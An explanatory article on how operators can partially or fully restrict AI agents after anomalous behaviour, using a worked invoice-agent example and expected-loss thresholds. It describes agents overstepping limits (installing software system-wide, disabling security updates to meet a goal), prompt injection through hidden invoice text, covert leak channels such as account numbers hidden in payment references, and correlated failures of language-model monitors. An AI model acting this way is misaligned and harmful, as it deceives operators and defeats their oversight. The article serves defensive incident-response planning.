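# Partial and full restriction of AI agents after anomalous behaviour

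## The options for restricting an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act on other systems as well as produce text. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork, and some of those agents eventually do something odd, such as opening a file unrelated to the task, writing to a stranger or deleting a record. Anomalous behaviour means actions outside an agent's task, instructions or usual pattern, whatever their cause. It can be harmless or the first sign of a theft, and the operator (the organisation that runs the agent) usually has to respond before it knows which.

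The bluntest option is to suspend the agent, which stops its work as well as the danger. A partial restriction removes some of the agent's duties or some of its access and lets it keep working. Duties are the work assigned to the agent. Access is what the agent is technically able to read, change or send, whether or not its duties require it. It is easy to reduce an agent's duties without noticing that its access is unchanged.

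### What an agent consists of

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an agent as code that runs in a computing environment and calls APIs, the interfaces through which programs make requests of one another. In a post on its security blog, AWS describes an agentic system as traditional software plus a loop of a language model and tools. These descriptions make agents sound less remarkable, but they are useful because they point anyone who wants to restrict an agent to its ordinary software parts.

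Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process invoices that arrive by e-mail. For each invoice, the agent reads the supplier's file of contracts, contacts and bank details, drafts a payment in the accounting system, and writes to the supplier if it finds a discrepancy. A nightly run sends the drafts to the bank. The model in this agent only turns text into text. The program that runs the model passes it the instructions and the newest invoice, reads the reply, and carries out any tool calls in it. The tools are functions such as "open supplier file", "create payment draft" and "send e-mail". Each tool relies on a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity and permission. Here the credentials are a role at the cloud provider that stores the supplier files, a key to the accounting system and a token for the accounts mailbox. The agent also has the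 data itself and a memory, in which the program saves notes for the next run ("this supplier invoices twice a month"). It can start further agents, for instance one that extracts the line items from a forty-page invoice.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists much the same components. One of its scenarios closely resembles that of the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks its permissions only on the day of deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow then gains all of that access, changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

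Credentials are the easiest of these parts to lose track of. Saul (2026), who manages AWS's incident response team for customers, told a workshop at NIST, the American standards institute, to catalogue them before an incident: execution roles, API keys, service accounts, the chains of trust between services, and delegation tokens, which let one program act on behalf of another. An agent on an employee's laptop is an even harder case, because it inherits all of that employee's files, credentials and network access.

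A company can also replace an agent's model but keep its memory, which may still contain poisoned entries. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a blog post by the security vendor Sophos, compares such an entry to a back door that loads in every session. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which considers agents with a hidden fault that a later event triggers, warns responders not to assume that a new model ends the incident. It lists the model, start-up prompts, plug-ins, tool definitions, memory databases, search indexes and saved summaries among the things to preserve and check.

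### Why the causes look alike

If an AI agent that handles invoices e-mails a supplier's bank details to an address that nobody in the finance department recognises, there are at least four possible explanations.

The anomaly may be a simple error, if the model misread a smudged address or made one up. It may be a misconfiguration, if somebody copied the agent's settings from a test system and left a contractor's address in the field for copies. It may be prompt injection, in which planted instructions hijack the agent. An invoice may have contained white text on a white background asking the agent to confirm the bank details to that address, and the model followed it as an instruction. Or the agent may have pursued its goal by unauthorised means. Because the company measures it by the number of invoices cleared, it may have mailed a supplier's scanned file that would not open to an outside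 conversion service. The six agencies' example of this last pattern is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they force a reboot.

In each of these cases, the mail log entry looks the same, with a valid token, the usual mailbox, an attachment and an address. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that actions under a trusted identity leave records that look legitimate, and that the same prompt can lead an agent to different actions on different days. Rerunning Tuesday's invoice may therefore not reproduce the problem. An incident can also have two causes at once. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company recalls a case in which Anthropic's models reached real outside systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner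 had left the test machines connected to the internet, and the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation.

The public often does not learn the cause of an incident, even long afterwards. The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24% of the disclosures gave the root cause in full. Some operators may have known the cause without fully disclosing it, so this figure does not show how often operators failed to find it.

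Official definitions nonetheless depend on the cause. In October 2026 NIST and two other American agencies published voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents, which the current American government calls "super intelligence" agents. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. It excludes actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately implanted back door, because it treats them as instructed by an adversary. By that definition, the Tuesday e-mail might be a control incident if the agent was taking a shortcut, but not if it was following instructions injected through an invoice.

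An expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, objected that nobody can apply this distinction during an incident. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises his sponsored article, which argues that investigators usually don't know the agent's intention at that point but do have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions, so they should first ask whose credentials the agent used. The argument suits what BeyondTrust sells, but it seems right for choosing a first restriction. Correcting the prompt may fix an error but will do little against a hijacker, and repairing the settings does nothing about an agent that takes shortcuts. An operator who does not know which of these four causes is responsible needs a measure that would work for any of them, and can move to a narrower one once the investigation has ruled some out.

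### The options, applied to the invoice agent

Closer monitoring leaves the agent's access unchanged. The company records every file that the agent opens and every message that it sends, and sets alerts on figures that should stay steady, such as supplier files opened per invoice. This may shorten the time to contain, which is the time from the first harmful action to the moment the agent can do no more harm, but only if a person or program is ready to act on the alert. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, a page of guidance for its cloud customers, warns that detection without containment lets identified problems continue, and that alerts produce too many false alarms without a baseline of normal behaviour for that particular agent. An e-mail takes a second to send, so monitoring alone will often record a leak without preventing it.

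When a human must approve each action, the payment and mail tools hold every request until a clerk releases it. The six agencies insist that the operator, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In practice, approval covers only actions with an outside effect, because few clerks will sign off every file the agent opens, so the agent keeps reading as before. Approval also depends on what the clerk can see. If a convincing forged letter about a supplier's new bank account has fooled the agent, it may well fool the clerk who reviews the agent's draft.

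Reassignment of duties gives the agent different work. The finance department might route new invoices to a person and have the agent answer suppliers' questions about late payments instead. It can do this in an afternoon by rewriting the agent's instructions, but the agent can still draft a payment if its payment key still works. Rewritten instructions are a weak restriction because they are text that the model reads, and a planted instruction carries nearly as much weight. The six agencies also note that agents may bypass system-level instructions in pursuit of an objective. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* states that "the model is never the control" and favours a policy engine that sits outside the model, checks each tool call and refuses by default.

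Scoping works on that key. It means narrowing permissions to named tools, data, destinations, amounts or times, and it is the after-the-fact version of least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its current task needs. Scoping comes in several kinds which do quite different things:

- Read-only tools stop the agent from drafting payments. They do nothing for confidentiality, and if the company forgets to count "send e-mail" as a form of writing, the Tuesday e-mail goes out again.
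- Access to fewer data sets caps the loss. If the agent can open only the files of suppliers with an open invoice, a hijacker gets those and no others.
- A block on outbound connections would have stopped the Tuesday e-mail itself. It does not stop the nightly payment run, which belongs to the accounting system, so a false draft still moves money out of the company.
- Limits on time and volume slow everything down. With 2,000 suppliers and a limit of 50 files a day, copying the lot takes forty days instead of an afternoon. For a single large payment the limit is irrelevant unless it also covers amounts.

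Scoping can also fail without the operator noticing. The agencies describe systems that check permissions only at start-up and then rely on the stored result, so an agent that is already running keeps access that the operator believes they have withdrawn.

Quarantine cuts the agent off from other systems while keeping its state for investigation, but the word has no settled meaning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, uses "risk-adaptive quarantine" for a milder set of measures: pausing tools that have effects, switching to dry runs, requiring a person's approval, revoking short-lived credentials, restricting outbound traffic and preserving the session. AWS uses the word to mean something close to suspension. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which covers far larger emergencies, similarly separates containment from removal, because a contained system may continue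 to exist as long as it cannot operate freely. Quarantine does not clear the session, so any bank details the invoice agent had already read stay in its working text and memory. If an investigator reconnects the agent too early, it will still have those details.

Full suspension of one agent means stopping it and revoking every credential it holds. For the invoice agent, those are the cloud role, the accounting key, the mailbox token, and any credentials held by the agent that reads line items. Invoices then wait, or people process them. AWS advises customers to have fallback systems and staff ready for when agents are offline, and this preparation makes suspension less disruptive. The next section uses decision theory and figures to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from a leak.

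The widest measure is to suspend the model wherever it runs. This makes sense when the fault seems to lie in the model itself, because every agent built on it may then share the fault. It also stops agents that have shown no sign of trouble. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, says that operators who cannot tell how far an incident reaches can end up suspending the whole system excessively. Suspending the model also leaves the credentials, the memory and the program in place. If the company has set the program to fall back on a second model when the first is unavailable, the invoice agent may be back at work within seconds, with the same planted instruction in its notes.

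The table takes each measure on its own. "Start" refers to further agents and new runs.

| Option | Can still read | Can still change | Can still send out | Can still start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | All supplier files, its mailbox, its memory | Payment drafts, its memory | E-mail to any address | Further agents |
| Closer monitoring | Everything, on record | Everything, on record | Everything, on record | Further agents, on record |
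| Human approval of each action | Everything, since approval rarely covers reading | Drafts that a clerk releases | E-mail that a clerk releases | Further agents, unless that needs approval too |
| Reassignment of duties | Everything | Payment drafts, though they are no longer its job | E-mail to any address | Further agents |
| Scoping: read-only tools | Everything | Its own memory | E-mail, unless the company counts sending as writing | Further agents with read-only tools |
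| Scoping: fewer data sets | Files of suppliers with open invoices | Drafts for those suppliers | Whatever it can still read | Further agents with the same data |
| Scoping: no outbound connections | Everything | Payment drafts, which the nightly run still pays | Nothing directly | Further agents inside the network |
| Scoping: limits on time and volume | Everything, slowly | Drafts up to the limit | E-mail up to the limit | Further agents, which escape the limit if each has its own |
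| Quarantine | What its session and memory already hold | Nothing outside its own environment | Nothing | Nothing outside its own environment |
| Full suspension of one agent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, if the company also revokes the further agents' credentials |
| Suspension of the model everywhere | Nothing, until another model takes over the program | Nothing, until then | Nothing, until then | Nothing, until then |

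### Duties and access

The row for reassignment differs from the row for no restriction only in the remark that payments are no longer the agent's job. An agent ordered to stop paying invoices can still read every supplier's bank details. Residual access is the access an agent keeps after a restriction takes effect. If only its duties change, the agent keeps all the access it had before.

An AI agent's access tends to be wider than its duties from the start. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar assistant that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. *Beyond Zero* (2026), which describes a company security system, gives the example of SalesGenie, an internal agent that has permission to read sales reports and tries to open a highly sensitive strategy document. The ordinary access check allows this because the agent and the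 employee it acts for both have valid certificates and authorised identities. A second check tests something close to duties. It compares the document with the employee's work, which is selling to financial firms in one region, and finds a mismatch. If it also finds a pattern of such requests and signs of an attempt to take data out, the system can revoke some or all of the agent's access.

Changing the agent's duties can still, in principle, make misuse easier to detect. Once the invoice agent has no payments to prepare, it has no good reason to open a bank-details file, so an action that used to be routine becomes suspicious. But the company has to tell the monitoring system about the change, and AWS recommends baselines that adapt to normal variation, which could in time come to treat the agent's stray file reads as normal. The change also doesn't prevent access, since the agent has already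 opened the file by the time the alert goes off.

The risk from the access an agent keeps after a partial restriction depends on what caused the anomaly, which the operator does not yet know. If the agent misread a smudged address on an invoice, taking invoices away prevents that error. If an attacker hijacked the agent, changing its task makes little difference, because the suppliers' letters it now answers can carry planted instructions just as easily as invoices could.

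### Why stopping the process is not suspension

The opposite mistake is to stop the agent's process without revoking its credentials. AWS's containment guidance lists this as a common error, because anyone or anything can then restart the agent with the same identity and permissions. A restart often requires no malice, since many companies have software that restarts whatever crashes, and a scheduled job will launch the invoice agent at six the next morning as usual. A thief who has copied the mailbox token can also use it without running the agent.

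AWS sets out a sequence for automatic containment. First, software saves a snapshot of the agent's current memory, active sessions and pending operations. Then it attaches a deny-all policy to the agent's role, which is the identity the agent uses in AWS's cloud. It keeps the role in place so that investigators can examine it. Finally, it notifies every workflow that depends on the agent of the quarantine, and those workflows switch to a safe fallback. AWS says that more than one person should authorise the agent's return and that the whole procedure should be tested every quarter.

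The order of these steps is debatable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends revoking access, blocking outbound traffic and making shared storage read-only before collecting evidence. Otherwise, the invoice agent can still send mail while the snapshot is being taken. Stopping the process wipes the working memory, but a deny-all policy does not itself stop the process, so revoking first need not destroy much of what AWS wants to save. For an agent that can move money or send files out, revoking first seems better, though some pending operations will fail and make the record harder to interpret.

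An agent's credentials can keep working after its process is killed. Cloud agents usually work with temporary credentials, which AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. If the invoice agent received its credentials at nine in the morning with the default lifetime and the company kills the process at ten, a copy of those credentials works until nine in the evening. The company can block the copy by changing the permissions behind the credentials, because AWS checks these at every request, though the change may take a few minutes to reach all systems. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a milder policy that refuses every temporary credential issued before a given moment. Legitimate users can obtain new ones and carry on, but so can the agent if it is still allowed to request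 them. This policy also doesn't affect long-term credentials. To end the agent's access, the company can use a deny-all policy instead.

These measures cover only one provider. The accounting key and the mailbox token may belong to other companies. Only the issuer can revoke a key that an agent stores, and the account holder who must request this may not know that the key has leaked. Lebanon24 gives the example of OpenCode, a coding-agent service, which told some customers in October 2026 that their keys to outside model providers had been exposed. The leak affected 1.4% of its users, some of whom reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* reports a practitioner's advice to give each agent its own key at each provider. If five agents share one accounting key, a company cannot revoke the invoice agent's access without also cutting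 off the other four, so it will be tempted to leave the key active.

### From restricting models to restricting agents

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapted the idea of a graded list of responses from incident response in cyber security, for developers of the most capable models. It sorts the possible corrections into five classes: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often anyone may use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. Developers would combine these according to the threat and apply them manually or through automatic triggers. Two of the listed restrictions are especially relevant to agents. One limits a model's autonomy, such as its ability to set itself new sub-goals or to carry out tasks rather than answer questions. The other limits its use of tools, such as web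 browsing and calls to other programs.

O'Brien and colleagues warned that shutdown, the last class, is likelier than a targeted restriction to break customers' applications and send them to a competitor, and that in some industries it could lead to deaths. They observed that Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either, and worried that companies would hesitate longer over models that were more widely relied on. In one of their two hypothetical cases, however, the company withdraws its model completely. It considers keeping the model open to a list of trusted customers but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts. The paper thus raised the risk of residual access three years before the incidents of 2026. It also conceded that the scheme is largely unenforceable for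 models whose weights anyone can download. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restated the list a year later as a spectrum of measures that developers can combine.

In this scheme "access" mostly means people's access to the model. For an agent, the model's access to everything else is more pressing, and most of what others have added since 2023 concerns that. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and credentials that expire when the job is done. *SoK* adds preserving the session and recording how long containment takes in drills. *AIR* (2026) builds the response into the agent's own loop. After each step the system checks for an incident, and if it finds one, the agent carries out a prepared remedy, ends the task and helps write a rule to prevent a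 repeat. Because the agent itself carries out the remedy, the design is much better suited to mistakes than to hijacking. A later section covers experiments on other designs that restrict agents step by step.

Returning an agent to work is also now a separate stage. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the American practices of October 2026 call for shutdown policies that cover failures of the monitoring system as well as misbehaviour. They also call for checking, before any agent restarts, that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. *Compositional Threat Analysis* proposes restoring network and messaging rights in steps, after issuing new credentials and doing a trial run with planted test data.

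Guidance on credentials still lags behind the rest. The TechRadar critic complains that the October practices cover monitoring of the model, surrounding program, host machine and network, but leave out the identities and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Participants in NIST's workshop, which drew more than 400 people, raised a similar concern. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many services, and said that containment by authorisation and the revocation of credentials need more work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its standard guide to incident response, with one part for cyber-security incidents involving AI and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

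## The theory: when a partial restriction costs less than suspension

Each restriction on the invoice agent costs the company some work and leaves some harm possible. Decision theory compares options like these by their expected loss, which is the average cost of choosing an option if the same situation came up many times:

expected loss = p·H + C

Here p is the probability that the agent will do harm if it can, H is the harm it could still do under the option, and C is the value of the work lost. If p is 1%, H is $200,000 and C is $15,000, the expected loss is $2,000 plus $15,000, or $17,000.

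Suspending an agent usually costs more work than restricting it and leaves less harm possible. The two options cost the same when

p·H_partial + C_partial = p·H_full + C_full

Subtracting p·H_full and C_partial from both sides gives p·(H_partial − H_full) = C_full − C_partial. Dividing by the bracket gives the threshold p\*, above which suspension is cheaper:

p\* = (C_full − C_partial) / (H_partial − H_full)

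The numerator is the extra work lost by choosing suspension over a partial restriction, and the denominator is the extra harm that suspension prevents. If a partial restriction prevents almost as much harm as suspension, the denominator is so small that p\* exceeds 100%, and suspension is never the better choice.

Doctors make a similar choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease for a physician who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat. She should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between, letting the result decide. A partial restriction also suits the middle range, but unlike a blood test, it reduces the harm as well as allowing time to learn more.

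In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2002), Lee, Fan and colleagues weighed the damage from each type of computer attack against the cost of responding. On their scale, a remote takeover of a machine does 100 points of damage and a response costs 60, so the defender should respond. A slow scan for open ports does 2 points of damage and a response costs 7, so the defender should only log it. Their rule compares the worst possible damage with the cost of a response and counts false alarms as a separate penalty, whereas the formula above accounts for them through p.

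### The invoice agent in dollars

Suppose the company takes the invoice agent off payments after the Tuesday e-mail. All dollar figures in this example are fictitious.

If the company leaves the agent's data access unchanged, the agent can still leak every supplier's contracts and bank details, which would cost $2,000,000. The lost work costs $10,000. If the company also limits the agent to a few suppliers' data, the possible harm falls to $200,000, but the lost work rises to $15,000 because a clerk has to answer the questions the agent no longer can. Full suspension costs $40,000 in lost work and still leaves $50,000 of possible harm, because somebody may have a copy of a key that the company forgot to revoke.

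Scoping the data costs $5,000 more in work than leaving access alone and prevents $1,800,000 more harm. Dividing the extra cost by the extra harm prevented gives a threshold of about 0.28%. Suspension costs $25,000 more than scoping and prevents another $150,000 of harm, so its threshold is about 16.7%. The company should therefore leave the data access alone if p is below 0.28%, scope it if p is between 0.28% and 16.7%, and suspend the agent if p is higher.

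The agent has the same duties whether or not the company scopes its data, so the two options differ only in residual access, which also determines when suspension becomes worthwhile. If the supplier files sit in a store that grants access to everything or nothing, the company can only leave the access in place or suspend the agent. Suspension then becomes worthwhile at a level of suspicion of about 1.5% ($30,000 divided by $1,950,000). If the company can narrow data access, it can keep the agent working up to a level of suspicion eleven times as high.

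Removing duties alone looks even weaker when compared with doing nothing, which loses no work. At a p of 0.28%, taking the agent off payments has to prevent at least $3,600,000 of harm to make up for the $10,000 of lost work. If false payments could cost the company less than that, removing duties while keeping access is never the best choice, whatever the value of p. The company should instead limit the data the agent can access, or leave the agent alone if it is trustworthy enough.

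Using one p for every option is a simplification, since removing duties can lower p itself if the cause was a simple error.

### Where the probability comes from

The company cannot observe p directly, but it can estimate it from how often sessions are harmful and how reliable its detector is. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, and the detector flags 90% of harmful sessions and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 sessions, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged sessions, or about 4.3%, are therefore harmful.

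Suppose a second detector has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first's. Of the sessions the first flagged, it also flags 81 of the 90 harmful ones and about 40 of the 1,998 harmless ones. About 67% of the sessions flagged by both detectors (81 of 121) are therefore harmful.

| Option | Expected loss with no information (p = 0.1%) | After one alarm (p = 4.3%) | After two independent alarms (p = 67%) |
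|---|---|---|---|
| Duties removed, data access kept | $12,000 | $96,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Duties removed, data scoped | $15,200 | $23,600 | $149,000 |
| Full suspension | $40,050 | $42,150 | $73,500 |

In this example, one alarm justifies scoping and two justify suspension. Leaving the data access in place is the best of the three options only before any alarm goes off, when the company has little reason to restrict the agent.

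An alarm from a detector that catches 90% of attacks may have only a 4.3% chance of being real, which is lower than most people expect. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the problem with a small computer network, assuming 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and the security officer would soon ignore them all. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, most of whom seemed to lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

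A second alarm could solve much of this problem if it were independent of the first, but alarms rarely are. Two detectors that read the same log will often react to the same harmless event. If a large supplier changes its bank and reissues 300 invoices, the agent opens an unusual number of files and writes to unfamiliar addresses, which sets off both a rule about file volume and a rule about recipients. Suppose the second detector also flags half of the sessions that the first wrongly flagged. Then only 7.5% of the sessions that set off both alarms are harmful, and scoping is still the better response. In this example, two alarms justify suspension only if the second detector repeats fewer than about a fifth of the first one's false alarms.

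Two language models used as monitors won't necessarily make independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. They did so substantially more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and when both were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

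Buying the monitors from different companies is of limited help, because different companies' models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is, and recommends measuring how their failures overlap. Answering test questions and making forecasts are different tasks from monitoring an invoice agent, so these figures cannot be used directly in the calculation, but they suggest that 67% is an upper limit for two similar monitors.

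The dollar figures are as doubtful as the probabilities. Lee and colleagues warned that attempts to quantify every factor usually produce misleading results, and recommended comparing rough magnitudes. In the example, rough figures are enough to justify scoping over leaving the data access in place. After one alarm, leaving it in place is cheaper only if a full leak would cost less than about $316,000, so scoping would still be right if the company had overestimated the cost of a leak sixfold. The choice between scoping and suspension is more sensitive to error. It reverses if the scoped agent can do $630,000 of harm instead of $200,000, and one forgotten search index containing all the supplier files might make that possible.

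### Leaks, changes and confinement

The formula counts all harm in dollars, but a company can undo some kinds of harm before they cost much. It can delete a false payment draft before the nightly run or restore a deleted record from a backup, but it cannot take back a file of bank details that has been emailed to a stranger.

Some leaked information loses its value once the owner knows about the leak. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of a military plan, which a commander may be able to replace with a different one. The owner of a leaked password can likewise change it, but a supplier's leaked prices keep their value even after the leak is known. The paper adds that computer systems rarely rely on discovering a leak and then responding, because nobody can guarantee that the owner will discover it. This is a reason for caution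 about restricting an agent to read-only tools, which removes only the harm that is easiest to reverse.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, explained why leaks are hard to notice. A customer who gives private data to somebody else's program can tell from wrong results that it did its job badly, but will generally see no sign that it passed the data to the program's owner. For the invoice agent, this affects p as well as H. The company based its estimate that 1 session in 1,000 is harmful on the harm it found, so the estimate probably misses some leaks.

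Confinement, in Lampson's sense, means running a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller. He listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak data. It can write the data to a file for the program's owner to collect later. It can hide the data in a legitimate message, such as the bill for its services. It can also vary its load on the computer while another program measures the slowdown and decodes the data from it.

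The invoice agent's equivalent of the bill is the payment reference, which the bank delivers to the payee. Suppose the company blocks the agent's outbound connections but still lets it draft payments. If the reference field holds 140 characters, it has room for several account numbers, and a hijacked agent could use it to send them to any supplier that the attacker controls. An agent that has merely made a mistake will not do this, so an outbound block protects much better against error than against an attacker.

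Lampson's rules for confinement are demanding. The program must keep no memory between calls, which would rule out the notes the invoice agent saves for its next run. Any untrusted program it calls must be confined too, which would apply to the further agents it starts. Forbidding calls to any other program would be enough to confine it, but he called that rule "quite impractical". His less strict alternative, for a customer who can accept some leakage, was to limit how much information can escape through the hidden channels. Scoping and volume limits follow the same reasoning when they are used to cap H rather than to prevent every leak.

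Least privilege dates from the same period. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the tradition to a 1974 article by Saltzer on the security of Multics, an early computer system with many simultaneous users. Saltzer listed five design principles in the article, and the following year he and Schroeder expanded it into their longer paper, which has eight, including least privilege. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves investigators fewer programs to check after a suspected misuse.

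If a company takes an invoice agent off payments but leaves its access unchanged, the agent no longer meets the rule of least privilege. An operator that follows this rule therefore has to review an agent's access every time it changes the agent's duties.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend granting access by explicit permission, so that anything not listed as allowed is closed. A mistake in such a list locks out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden items leaves something open and may go unnoticed in normal use. A company that limits its agent's access in a hurry should therefore list the suppliers whose files the agent may open, rather than the forbidden ones.

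### Speed, shared faults and the value of watching

An operator might prefer to wait for better evidence before choosing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* works out how long a defender should wait after an intrusion signal, given that most signals are false. In its simulations, a simple waiting rule did better than the common practice of acting after a set number of alarms. But waiting makes sense only if it allows little harm, and agents work quickly enough that even a short wait can allow a lot.

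*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that took the word "continue" as permission to install software. It moved from its own project to the whole system, then attempted administrator operations, and never checked whether it had authority. A researcher noticed and stopped it after 12 minutes. A second agent, whose job was oversight, found and removed one unauthorised package 18 hours after the incident began. A later investigation found 107 unauthorised directories and a damaged registry, and the full assessment took days. An agent copying 2,000 supplier files over a four-hour afternoon would copy about 100 of them in 12 minutes.

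The formula also considers only the agent that set off the alarm. If the company runs twenty agents on one model and the fault is in the model, the other nineteen may be almost as dangerous, and restricting only the first leaves most of the harm possible. If the cause was an instruction planted in one invoice, the alarm is much weaker evidence about agents that never read it. Suspending all twenty stops twenty times as much work as suspending one, so the operator first needs some evidence that the fault is shared. The operator should also avoid replacing the agent with another copy of the same model, or asking such a copy to judge what happened.

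The usual argument for letting a suspect agent continue is that the operator can learn from watching it. The formula can be used to calculate how much that information would have to be worth. At a p of 30%, the expected loss is $55,000 if the company suspends the invoice agent and $75,000 if it scopes it, so watching the scoped agent is worthwhile if the company expects to learn something worth more than $20,000. That is plausible if the evidence would reveal how an attacker got in. If the agent keeps its data access, the expected loss is $610,000, and the evidence would have to be worth more than $555,000. Observation is generally worth paying for only after the operator has limited the harm the agent can do.

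### Restricting step by step or freezing first

An operator can act on these estimates under one of two general policies. It can restrict an agent step by step and terminate it only if the milder measures fail, or it can freeze the agent immediately and restore its access step by step as the investigation clears it.

Several recent designs restrict agents gradually. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes reducing an agent's authority as evidence of its reliability weakens, by narrowing the actions it may take, lowering its limits or requiring more approvals, but did not test this response. *AgentCap* (2026), under its default settings, withdraws write access after a second anomaly and isolates the agent after a third. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reserves termination for critical violations that graduated measures have failed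 to contain.

The best argument for this policy is that most alarms are false. In the example above, 1,998 of the 2,088 alarms concern harmless sessions. The company's total expected loss is about $88 million if it responds to every alarm with a full suspension, but about $49 million if it responds with scoping, even though the harmful sessions then do more damage.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked in model risk management at Barclays, point out that a trading agent stopped mid-task may leave the bank with unhedged positions, which expose it to losses if prices move. They also state that wrongly halting a legitimate workflow is often costlier than occasionally missing a violation. They were discussing rules about the order and timing of approvals, and gave no cost figures. Their claim seems likely to hold when the missed violation is a late signature,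 and much less likely when it is a leak of every supplier's bank details.

Some mathematical results support moving gradually. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves that, for a defender with only one possible response, an optimal policy is to use it once the probability of an intrusion passes a threshold. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) extends this to a series of responses. On its emulated company network, the defender could revoke user certificates, then block suspicious addresses, and finally close the gateway to everybody. The paper proves that, if heavier alerts point more strongly to an intrusion, each response in an optimal policy requires at least as much confidence as the one before it, so closing the gateway has the highest threshold.

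This result depends on two assumptions that fit a suspect agent badly. First, the defender loses a fixed amount for every 30 seconds that an intrusion continues, so a slow response loses only a little more than a fast one. But a leak can do most of its damage in the first few seconds. Second, the order of the responses is fixed in advance, so the theorem determines when to take each step but not whether the order is sensible. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) has the defender start with the cheapest response. For the invoice agent, that means removing its duties and keeping its data access, which after one alarm is by far the worst of the three options in the table. A gradual policy should begin with the step that removes the most harm for each dollar of lost work.

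Freezing an agent first can be cheaper than scoping it if the freeze is short. Suppose that suspension costs $40,000 and scoping costs $15,000, each spread evenly over ten eight-hour working days. Suspension then costs about $310 more per hour. After one alarm, there is a 4.3% chance that suspension prevents an extra $150,000 of harm, so its expected benefit is about $6,500. If the agent could do that harm almost immediately, freezing it is cheaper than scoping it as long as the company resolves the alarm within about 21 working hours. The threshold probability of preventing the harm, above which suspension is cheaper, falls from 16.7% for the full ten days to about 0.42% for a two-hour freeze. A freeze also works before anybody knows the cause, as long as it covers the agent's credentials.

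Whether this works in practice depends on how quickly the operator can clear an innocent agent. In the system *Beyond Zero* describes, some restrictions end when the user passes an automatic check, while others end only when the security team decides, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager. An agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence, so releasing it will probably take staff time. The investigation in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* took days, and in the invoice example a freeze of three working days would already cost more than scoping. If stopping the agent abruptly costs an immediate $6,500 or more, as it easily could on a trading desk, freezing it after a single alarm doesn't pay, however short the investigation is.

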